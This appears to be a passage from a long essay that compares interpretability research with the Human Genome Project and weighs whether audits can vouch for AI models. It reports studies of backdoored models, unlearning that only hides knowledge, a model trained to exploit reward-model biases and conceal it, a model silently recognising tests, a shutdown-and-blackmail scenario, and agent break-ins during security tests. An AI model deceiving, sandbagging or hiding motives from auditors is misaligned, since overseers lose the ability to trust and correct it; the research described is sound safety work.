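Arora and colleagues had already made a case for neurons in January 2026, nine months before the essay, when they published their comparison with sparse autoencoders and used neurons to build a complete method for tracing circuits. In November, Goodfire published measurements to support Cammarata's claims. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few of the groups for each token.

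They began by switching off the neurons that seemed not to matter, which were the 92.2% of the selected experts' neurons with the weakest activations on each pass through the model. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A researcher who wants to explain one prediction can therefore ignore most of these neurons, with some reduction in accuracy. The result does not show that the model could do without them altogether, because which neurons are weakest depends on the text. A small rise in loss can also represent a good deal of training, so how serious this one is depends on what the model can no longer do.

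Tigges and colleagues then asked how many functions a neuron has. Besides the text that activates a neuron, they traced which earlier parts of the model drive it and which later parts use its output. They then grouped its activations into modes, each with its own pattern of connections. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for "tornado". They acknowledge that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

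Finally, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Task for an AI model given only the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations, token by token, after the researchers have removed it | Repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired |
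| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a sample of 10 billion tokens |

Even with 95% accuracy, most of the judge's detections can be false alarms if a neuron is rarely active. Suppose that a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000 and that the judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. It would flag about 51 passages, about 50 of them wrongly. The simulation is a much harder test, because the description has to replace the neuron inside the working model. It resembles the test in which Olah and colleagues set a curve detector's weights by hand, but here an AI model imitates the neuron's output and nobody has to explain how the neuron computes it.

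All of these results are best for strong activations. Most of a neuron's influence comes from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations, which the descriptions also predict most precisely. This helps in explaining ordinary text, but the descriptions may miss causes of rare behaviour, since a weak activation could matter in an unusual case without affecting the average loss.

### What a neuron adds, and the Jacobian lens

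To understand a neuron, researchers also need to know how it affects the rest of the model. A neuron in a language model multiplies a fixed list of numbers, $d$, by its activation, $a$, and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. But $d$ is not in words, and later layers transform it before the model chooses its next token.

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates such a direction into words. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which show how much each number in an output changes when a researcher slightly changes each number in the input. For the lens, the input is the residual stream at some layer, and the output is its final state. Researchers average these tables over many positions in many texts to get one table, $J$, for each layer. If $U$ is the table that the model itself uses to turn the final state into scores for tokens,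 the reading for a neuron is

$$\text{scores} = U J d$$

The highest-scoring tokens suggest what the neuron makes the model more likely to output. Applying the same calculation to the whole residual stream at a given layer, instead of to $d$, gives a rough reading of the concepts the model is using there.

The average can be misleading. If a slope is 1 at nine positions and $-20$ at a tenth, the average is $-1.1$, which has the wrong sign for nine of the ten. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of October 2026, Kola Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, calculates a table for each cluster and combines the tables with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The new lens showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better. The result is still one fixed table per layer, so it describes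 what a direction usually does, which may differ from what it does in an unusual context.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, used J-lens readings, descriptions and the passages that most activate each neuron to choose neurons for safety work. In a companion article, they had examined the old objection that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still contribute one concept in a recipe and another in a contract, as the modes found by Tigges and colleagues allow, so a researcher would have to look at the context to know which concept it was contributing.

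Neurons proved useful for the narrower goals the large teams had adopted. Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors need extra training or labelled examples, but neurons are already part of the model. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that using neurons to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods.

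Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to audit models that had acquired hidden behaviours through further training, such as a backdoor set off by a particular trigger. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, which helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

Shone and Dunlap used the same approach on models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who looked only at the model's lower test score would have thought the knowledge was gone. This result shows that an incomplete explanation of a model can still reveal a fault that matters for safety.

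### Does a readable neuron make an understood network?

Cammarata's essay drew attention well beyond the field. *Media Monitor* reports that one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. The financial stake is no reason to dismiss the results, but it makes the separate work by Arora and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap more valuable.

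Other researchers were unimpressed. Christopher Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay misled the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Potts's criticism was fairer in October than it is now, because the November studies tested several of the essay's claims, but those studies did much less to address Hilton's criticisms.

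Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of poles whose main function a researcher can name. As Olah said of the wheel detector, a name is only a label until someone explains how the network computes the feature. Researchers also cannot yet name every pole's function. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, the 2% to 4% they do not understand would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

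The number of neurons involved in a single task is another difficulty. In a study of 23 models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. For example, if a model with 1 million neurons needs 5% of them and a model with 10 million needs 1%, the number needed doubles from 50,000 to 100,000. So the percentage can fall from one generation of models to the next while the explanation a person would have to read gets longer.

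The problem with connections remains even when neurons are easy to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson could interpret many of the features in their one-layer model but still estimated that about 8 million connections mattered. A language model layer usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions in which neurons write must overlap even if each neuron's job is clear, and some connections between neurons will probably be accidental. An account of the neurons also leaves out attention, which is not made of neurons in this sense.

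Shone and Dunlap found that models store facts across many neurons, though the pair could still interpret how the models do this. Researchers would therefore have to read a combination of neurons to find out which facts a model stores about a subject, even if each neuron had a single clear function. Cammarata agrees that nobody yet knows how much combinations matter, and has said that the good news is limited and not a full solution.

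The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but asks how well it would hold up on text unlike the samples used to describe the neurons. The post suggests trying invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, and prompts written to make a model misbehave. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would. Predicting when a neuron will be active does not yet meet that standard, because the same activation can contribute to a harmless answer or a dangerous one.

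## Where the two histories match and where they differ

Each field made several promises, and they turned out differently. The table therefore lists answers to the four questions for each main promise, rather than one verdict for each field.

| Promise | Due | Technical stage completed? | Payoff so far | New layer declared necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome sequence: predictive tests for a dozen conditions | 2010 | Yes, in 2003 | Yes, though the tests for common diseases were weak | No |
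| Genome sequence: a transformation of medicine | 2015 to 2020, later 2020 to 2030 | Yes, in 2003 | Partial, mainly for rare diseases and some cancers | Yes: proteins, gene regulation, epigenetic marks |
| Maps of regulatory DNA and epigenetic marks: new ways to prevent and treat disease | No date | No; biologists have not located every enhancer | Partial; one sickle-cell treatment acts on an enhancer | Yes: the regulatory network of each type of cell |
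| Neurons and circuits (2020): a basis for testable claims about behaviour | No date | No; only a small part of one image model | Little outside research | Yes: features spread over several neurons |
| A full list of features (2022): showing that a model will not do certain harmful things | No date | No; even the largest dictionaries had gaps | Not delivered, though some features helped to find or correct faults | Yes: the useful connections, and perhaps different units |
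| Narrower safety work (2025 to 2026): monitors, audits and investigations | Within 6 to 18 months at Anthropic | No single stage to complete | Some early successes | No |

Of the Human Genome Project's promises, only the one to transform medicine looks much like a receding target. Its date kept moving back, and biologists turned to new layers. But they had announced most of those layers before they finished the sequence, and some of the promised benefits arrived while they were still studying the new layers.

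Interpretability researchers, by contrast, have never finished a stage, so strictly speaking the field has not had a receding target. They turned from neurons to features after explaining a small part of one image model, and they were looking for better units before they had a complete dictionary of features.

The history of interpretability is harder to learn from because its stages were left unfinished. Biologists completed their list and found out what they could and could not do with it, whereas nobody knows how useful a complete list of a language model's features would have been. If Cammarata is right that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, they also had a poor reason to move on from studying neurons. Most of the field's promises had no date, so it is hard to call them late. An exception is Eric Ho's estimate that the field would figure it all out in 2028, which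 is still in the future.

### What makes an analogy worth anything

An argument from analogy concludes that two things that are alike in known ways are probably alike in another. The conclusion at issue here is that interpretability, like the Human Genome Project, will fulfill its largest promise late and in a narrower form.

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments from analogy in two columns, one for each thing being compared (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, 2013). The rows show likenesses and differences between the two things, while each column shows the relations within one of them, especially causal ones. Known likenesses form the positive analogy, known differences the negative analogy, and points not yet known to be either the neutral analogy. These terms go back to John Maynard Keynes.

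Neutral points may turn out to be similarities or differences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which worked for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron. Similarly, we don't know whether an explanation that works for a one-layer language model will work for a large one until someone tries it.

In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. He could have listed many more similarities without learning whether anything lived there. Hesse therefore also required that the similarities be causally connected to the outcome in the better-known case, and that none of the essential causes be known to be missing from the other case. Physicists had long reasoned about heat as if it were a flowing fluid, for example, but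 they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved as it flows. The philosopher Paul Bartha later refined this, arguing that whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion being drawn.

The comparison depends on why the genome's medical benefits came late. One reason was that biologists did not know what most of the sequence did or how its parts worked together. The other was that turning knowledge into a treatment takes time. For example, the lack of a safe way to deliver a working gene delayed some gene therapies by at least 20 years.

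The second cause of the medical delay, the need to test treatments and deliver them to patients, has almost no counterpart in a neural network. Transluce researchers corrected a model's mistake about 9.11 and 9.9 without facing either problem. Editing a model without side effects is still hard, as Ho admitted, but a failed attempt takes only minutes or days. Much of the medical delay is therefore no guide to interpretability, though the part that came from ignorance may be.

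### Three likenesses

In both fields, researchers could not tell from a list of parts what the parts do together. This similarity meets Hesse's causal condition, because that ignorance is what held medicine back.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use examples from neuroscience to explain why the gap is so hard to close. Researchers can often read information from a part of the brain that does not use it. For example, they can decode from many visual areas what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of those areas predict how the person will categorise it. Switching off a part of the brain can also mislead researchers. When they suddenly silence one area in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song is disrupted at once, but after permanent damage to the same area the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing also disturbs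 the circuits that depend on that area.

Similarly, when researchers remove one of a language model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, later parts of the model partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. A test like the one Gurnee and colleagues ran on French neurons therefore shows that a neuron matters, but not exactly what it contributes.

The second likeness, that researchers named new layers when the payoff did not come, is less informative than it looks, because neuroscientists did the same. They first studied single cells that respond to a face or a bar at a particular angle, then patterns across many cells, then how those patterns change over time. Hu and colleagues write that interpretability research on image models followed "a remarkably similar historical path". But they regard the neuroscience as progress, because researchers replaced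 a vague question about how the brain recognises objects with several precise ones. New layers also fail the causal condition, since studying gene regulation did not delay any treatments and at least one treatment depended on it.

In both fields, narrow uses also came before general understanding. The cholesterol drugs and the sickle-cell treatment did not require a full account of the cell, and Anthropic's researchers did not need a full account of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to weaken its representation of being tested. In each case, one part or one direction had a large effect on the outcome. Height, by contrast, has 12,111 known variants that each have almost no effect. We don't yet know whether dangerous behaviour in AI models is usually more like sickle-cell disease or more like height. This is a neutral point in Hesse's sense, and it may be the most important one.

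### Differences that favour neither side consistently

The genome project had a defined endpoint, but there is no agreed endpoint for understanding a neural network. Hu and colleagues say the field has no general logic for getting from its results to claims about mechanisms.

Even a complete list of features might not be the only correct one. Hu and colleagues cite a study of independently trained sparse autoencoders, which found that the subspaces covered by the features were stable from one autoencoder to the next, but the individual features were not. Similarly, north and east are enough to describe the way to any place on a map, but so are north-east and north-west. If features are like that, two teams could each finish a list and still disagree about the model's basic parts.

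Without an agreed endpoint, a goal is easier to extend, because a critic can always ask for one more level of explanation. It is also easier to declare success too early.

The human genome changes so slowly that biologists can still build on the sequence of 2003, while AI companies release new models every few months. An explanation that takes three years to complete could describe a model that hardly anyone still uses. How serious this is depends on how much of the explanation carries over to newer models. In some studies that Hu and colleagues cite, a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training and across models of different sizes, even when different components carried it out. Shone and Dunlap found that when developers train an existing model further, it reuses functions its neurons already had. Work on a model may therefore remain partly valid for later versions of it.

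Findings about the neurons in one network may not apply to networks with a different design. In the LessWrong post on datasets, testingthewaters thinks at least some of the recent neuron results should transfer to the leading companies' models, perhaps until fully recurrent architectures, which feed their own results back in as input, become the norm. Nobody outside those companies can check this, because the companies do not publish their architectures.

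The return to neurons has no clear counterpart in genomics. No large group of biologists studied proteins and gene regulation and then concluded that the sequence would have been enough. The nearest case is the missing heritability of height, much of which turned out to lie in ordinary DNA variants rather than epigenetic marks. But biologists still needed to study proteins and gene regulation to explain how those variants work.

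The neuron studies suggest something stronger, that features were partly unnecessary as a layer of explanation. One of them, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. If such results hold up in the largest models, the turn to features was partly a mistake that researchers could correct. That would count against the idea that every explanation of a network will need another one beneath it, though it would not make the connections between neurons easier to read.

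### The pessimists' case

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the problem is more basic than the choice of unit. Their AI Frontiers article of May 2025 describes AI models as complex systems, in which weak, nonlinear connections join huge numbers of components. Scientists who study such systems start with large-scale patterns. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule of air, and few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of single neurons. Removing entire layers from a language model can often leave its overall behaviour much the same, which suggests to Hendrycks and Hiscott that the organisation matters more than any single component.

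They next argue that any explanation short enough to be useful must leave things out. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a compression of more than a billion to one. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. The first things left out are the unusual cases that fit no simple rule, which are often the cases in which a model is dangerous.

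They also point to the field's record. In 2020 researchers tested saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a model's decision. The maps barely changed when the researchers randomized some of the model's layers, so the maps could not have shown much about what the model had learned. In 2021 another team found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task. They found components that seemed responsible, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

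Genomics supports them better than the weather does, because if the omnigenic model is right, even a complete list of the genes that affect a disease explains very little.

The argument about size shows only that no paragraph can replace a model. A paragraph can still answer a particular question, such as whether the model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. The sickle-cell treatment rests on an explanation about a paragraph long, and it works in an organism more complex than any neural network.

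The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Tigges and colleagues can describe neurons best when the neurons are strongly active, and most methods are judged by their average performance, from which developers learn little about rare failures. But the charge that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is now outdated. Later in 2025, Anthropic's researchers used a model's internals to show that its perfect score on alignment tests was false. Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly reply that this method resembled the one they recommend and report having used, which works with patterns across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap's audits are better evidence against them, because the audits started from single neurons.

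### Potts's reply

In August 2025, Potts answered the claim that good models cannot be interpretable in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He wrote that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". He argued that they should be much easier to understand than living things, and that biologists seem undaunted by the harder task. Ho had made a similar case in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, stressing that researchers have perfect access to a model and can run as many controlled experiments as their computers allow.

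An earlier experiment tests this reasoning. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. A group called Visual6502 had taken the chip out of its casing, photographed it through a microscope and worked out how all its 3,510 transistors were connected. The resulting simulation could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording could measure every wire and change any transistor. The system was also closed, deterministic and entirely designed by people.

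"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated chip running three video games. One experiment removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game because they form simple circuits, such as adders, that the game happened to need. A careless researcher could wrongly conclude that such a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. The other methods also found structure in the data without revealing how the chip processes information.

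Access to the chip was therefore not enough to understand it. Engineers understand it very well using concepts such as registers and adders, which the experiments did not supply. The network is harder to understand than the chip because nobody designed its circuits, so Potts's "designed and built ourselves" is only half true.

The experiment doesn't show that networks are beyond understanding. Jonas and Kording used only the three games as inputs, and they thought simpler programs, each isolating one operation, might have produced more meaningful results. Interpretability researchers routinely isolate operations this way, for instance when they replace Dallas with a city in another state and see which features change. Access to a network's internals helps a researcher who already has a good hypothesis more than one who has none.

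Potts wrote that interpretability had "not really come close" to making AI safer, and that the gains so far had mostly come from testing how models behave, adjusting their training and designing the surrounding software well. His example was an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the model's training and its instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's circuits played no part. Goodfire's essay uses the same episode to argue for interpretability, because testers had felt before the release that something was off but had no tool to find out what. Both readings are reasonable, but Goodfire's relies on what interpretability might have done rather than on what happened.

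Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make the model misbehave, and invest in interpretability for when such tests began to fail. They began to fail sooner than his essay suggests. The false score on Claude Sonnet 4.5's tests is the kind of success story he said he lacked, but it is only one case.

### One precedent is not a base rate

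Even a close analogy between the genome and neural networks would be an argument from one case, and people choose cases that suit their conclusions. Roelof Botha cited the genome project as an encouraging example because CRISPR followed. Someone who wants to show that interpretability's goals keep getting further away would cite the same project for its unmet promises. Potts, one of the optimists, lists fields that people once thought irrelevant, including number theory, which became essential to encryption, and neural networks themselves. The list contains only eventual successes, so it can't show how often neglected fields succeed.

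Base rates exist for medical promises. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* tracks 101 articles, published in leading science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a major clinical use for a technology. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of these technologies in randomised trials, and 19 had at least one positive result. Only five were licensed for clinical use, and one was widely used. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions* (2024) covers 281 treatments that researchers had first tried in animals more than ten years earlier. Half of them reached a human study, and 5% received approval.

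Next to these figures, the genome project looks less like a failure, and it may seem a poor choice for anyone who wants a typical disappointment. But a programme that produces many findings has many chances. If each of 100 independent findings had a 5% chance of leading to a treatment, the chance of at least one treatment would be

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

The same arithmetic works against a complete explanation. Suppose an account of a network has 100 necessary parts, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that the whole account is right is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Real findings are not independent, and the numbers are only illustrative, but the arithmetic shows why a large field can expect some narrow successes even if its most ambitious goal is very unlikely to be met.

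The base rate also depends on which cases are counted. In the animal studies, 1% of treatments for circulatory diseases won approval, compared with 20% for cancer (three of only 15). All of these figures reflect the delays and failures of human trials, which research on neural networks does not require.

Goodfire's essay notes that computer vision, language processing and generative modelling each went from academic curiosity to world-changing technology within a few years once people scaled them up. Computer vision did produce useful results quickly, but researchers could train a program on labelled photographs, count its mistakes and keep whatever reduced them, without having to understand why it worked. In that respect, computer vision resembles the effort to make sequencing cheaper more than the search for cures.

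The Human Brain Project is closer to interpretability's original aim. The European Union launched it in 2013, and its founder, Henry Markram, said it would be able to simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023), about 500 scientists worked on it, and it received €607 million of a promised €1 billion. In 2014 its leaders cut much of the research on cognition, 18 laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. The project later changed direction several times, and it ended in September 2023 without producing the simulation.

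The project still produced useful things. Its researchers mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions, and a trial with 356 patients began testing whether computer models of their brains could help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures. But Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* describes a kinder verdict from a panel that credited the project with a transformative impact on brain research. EBRAINS is the project's successor, but the panel was independent. Both judgements can be right, because the panel assessed the research as a whole, while Frégnac was looking for the understanding that the project had promised.

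This history resembles interpretability's more closely than the genome project's does. Both efforts set an ambitious goal, finished no stage of it, changed direction and then produced narrower tools that people could use. Some of the causes differed. The project's scientists could not read or rerun a living brain, and poor management delayed them. In the Scientific American article, first published in Nature, David Hansel, a Paris neuroscientist who was not involved, said that the project had no list of reasonable questions to answer and that its goal was basically "to understand the brain". Interpretability researchers who want to understand a whole network have the same difficulty, but those who build a detector for harmful requests can count its mistakes, as the computer vision researchers could.

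## What this means for dates by which interpretability could vouch for a model

The heads of two AI companies have put dates on interpretability's larger promises. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between April 2030 and April 2035.

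He used "MRI" to mean a checkup with a high probability of finding many kinds of fault, even in very advanced models. Developers would use it to look for tendencies to deceive or seek power, and for weaknesses that let users trick a model into breaking its rules. They would scan a model, train it further to fix any faults, and scan it again, much as doctors use scans to follow a disease.

The 2027 goal is hard to score because Amodei did not list the problems or define "reliably". A fair test would give auditors many models, some sound and some with faults, including faults that arose in ordinary training. The auditors would have to find more than half of the faults without wrongly flagging many sound models. In the nearest published result, from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI auditors with a new interpretability tool uncovered one model's planted motive in 12% to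 15% of attempts. That is far from "most", though it comes from a single hard case and isn't an average over all problems. If "by 2027" means before 2027 begins, Anthropic has less than four weeks left and will almost certainly miss the goal. If it means by the end of 2027, Anthropic has almost 13 months left.

The MRI for neural networks can't be called overdue until 2035. To qualify as one, a tool would need a high measured success rate on leading models, including on faults its designers had not anticipated. As of December 2026, nobody has such a tool.

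Eric Ho made a larger forecast. When Sonya Huang asked him in the Sequoia Capital interview whether people would ever confidently understand the features, circuits and weights of a neural network, and in what year, he said 2028 and added "hold me to this". A little earlier, he had joked that in 2035 he would look back on how wrong his predictions had been. He also thought the answer might not involve features and circuits at all and might require "a reconceptualization" of what happens inside a model. Goodfire's return to neurons could be part of that. But a full understanding would have to include the connections between the parts, and Turner and colleagues still had about 8 million that mattered in a model with one layer. Ho's date is two years away, and on present evidence, meeting it would take an unexpected advance.

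### What a clean scan is worth

Finding a problem in a model is a different task from showing that it has none. Investigators who notice a suspicious activation can suppress it, watch what the model does and search the training data for a cause. If they notice nothing, they have no lead to follow, and how far they can vouch for the model depends on how often their method misses problems.

Suppose that 20% of models like the one being scanned have a hidden problem, and that the scan raises a false alarm for 5% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models, 800 are sound and 760 of those get a clean result. If the scan catches half of the problems, 100 of the 200 faulty models also get a clean result, so the chance that a model with a clean scan is faulty is $100/860$, or about 12%. If the scan catches 95%, only 10 faulty models get through, and the chance is $10/770$, or about 1.3%. In general, with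 a prior chance $p$, a catch rate $c$ and a false-alarm rate $f$,

$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{clean scan}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

| Share of hidden problems the scan catches | Chance of a problem after a clean scan | Chance of a problem after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 18% | 43% |
| 50% | 12% | 71% |
| 95% | 1.3% | 83% |
| 99.6% | 0.1% | 83% |

If a scan catches only half of all problems, an alarm is a good reason to worry, but a clean result offers little reassurance. If Anthropic met its 2027 goal in the weakest sense, by detecting slightly more than half of model problems, a clean result would lower the chance of a problem only from 20% to about 12%.

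The 20% is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. But whatever the starting odds, a clean scan multiplies them by $(1-c)/(1-f)$, which is about 0.53 for the scan that catches half and 0.05 for the one that catches 95%.

In Amodei's cycle of scanning and treatment, developers might retrain a model until its scan is clean. Doctors rarely face the problem this creates, which is that the training may remove the sign the scan detects without fixing the fault. The catch rate measured before retraining would then overstate how often the scan finds faults.

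Searches can miss evidence even when it is in plain text. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. AI agents helped search roughly 141,000 transcripts, and the company disclosed three incidents on 30 July. The company had overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in them, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This was not interpretability research, but a motive hidden in a model's activations should be harder to find than a break-in recorded in a transcript.

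### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's auditors now have a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from three copies of the same language model. The first copy is the model under study and stays fixed. The second, the verbalizer, receives one of its activation vectors, $h$, in place of a word in the prompt and writes a description, $z$, of up to about 500 tokens. The third, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training adjusts the second and third copies to minimise the average error

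$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt vector. If the first model represents the user as a Russian speaker and the description leaves this out, the reconstruction will probably be worse, so training favours descriptions that include it. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation vector. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The researchers first trained the two copies on text summaries written by another Claude model, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

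This is the same trade-off as in a sparse autoencoder, with sentences in place of a dictionary of features. The error term doesn't reward a description for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

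Some content in the descriptions is made up. One description, for a rhyme about a rabbit, quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the text. Broad themes are right more often than details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers therefore use the descriptions as leads and check them by other means.

They did this during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt had reached the word "vodka", the only obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they searched the training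 data and found such examples.

In another case, the auditors gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. That is a reasonable reading, but the graph supports only the early calculation, and the evidence that there was no plan comes from the descriptions alone.

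The most important result for safety testing concerns models that recognise a test without saying so. One test checked whether Opus 4.6 would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files. The descriptions indicated that it recognised the test 16% of the time, though it never wrote that it had. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

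Nobody can check these figures against what the model really represented, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect them. They weakened or strengthened the model's representation of being tested, and they rewrote the test questions to be more realistic. The measured rates mostly moved in the expected direction, though some of the shifts were small enough to be noise. The percentages also depend on an arbitrary rule, which counts a transcript if the description of any one of 50 sampled tokens refers to a test.

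The tool also missed suspicions that the model had written out in a test where it learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. Opus 4.6 wrote that this might be a test more often than the tool's descriptions indicated it. The sample covered only fifty tokens of a response thousands of tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion often did not mention it.

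### Faults that nobody planted

To measure a catch rate, researchers need to know which models are faulty, so they usually plant the faults themselves. In the test with the 12% to 15% success rate, the faulty model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic had trained it on documents about an imaginary Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores.

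An AI agent had to discover the motive behind this odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, it succeeded at least 12% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is real progress, because auditors may not be able to find the data that causes an actual fault, which may be very rare or may not exist in any one place.

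But the test had two advantages that a real audit might lack. One was that the researchers knew which layer to try. They read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they tried a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but never the motive that connected them. An auditor looking for an unknown fault has no earlier work to guide the choice of layer.

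The other was that the model had words for its motive, because it had read about reward-model bias in its training documents. A fault that develops in ordinary training may have no such description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in a model cannot be put into words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

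A high score on planted faults could therefore be badly misleading. Suppose that a scan catches 95% of faults like the planted ones and 20% of all others, and that only a third of real faults are like the planted ones. Its true catch rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.95 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.20 = 0.45$$

and a clean scan leaves about a 13% chance of a problem, ten times what the auditors would calculate from their test. They could not discover this by planting more faults of the same kind. The blood test for ovarian cancer had looked just as reliable in its own test group.

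Even for planted faults, it takes a lot of evidence to establish a high catch rate. To be 95% confident that a scan misses no more than 5% of them, auditors would have to find 59 different faults in a row, because $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$. For a catch rate of 99.6%, they would have to find about 750. Repeated audits of a single model with a single motive count as one fault.

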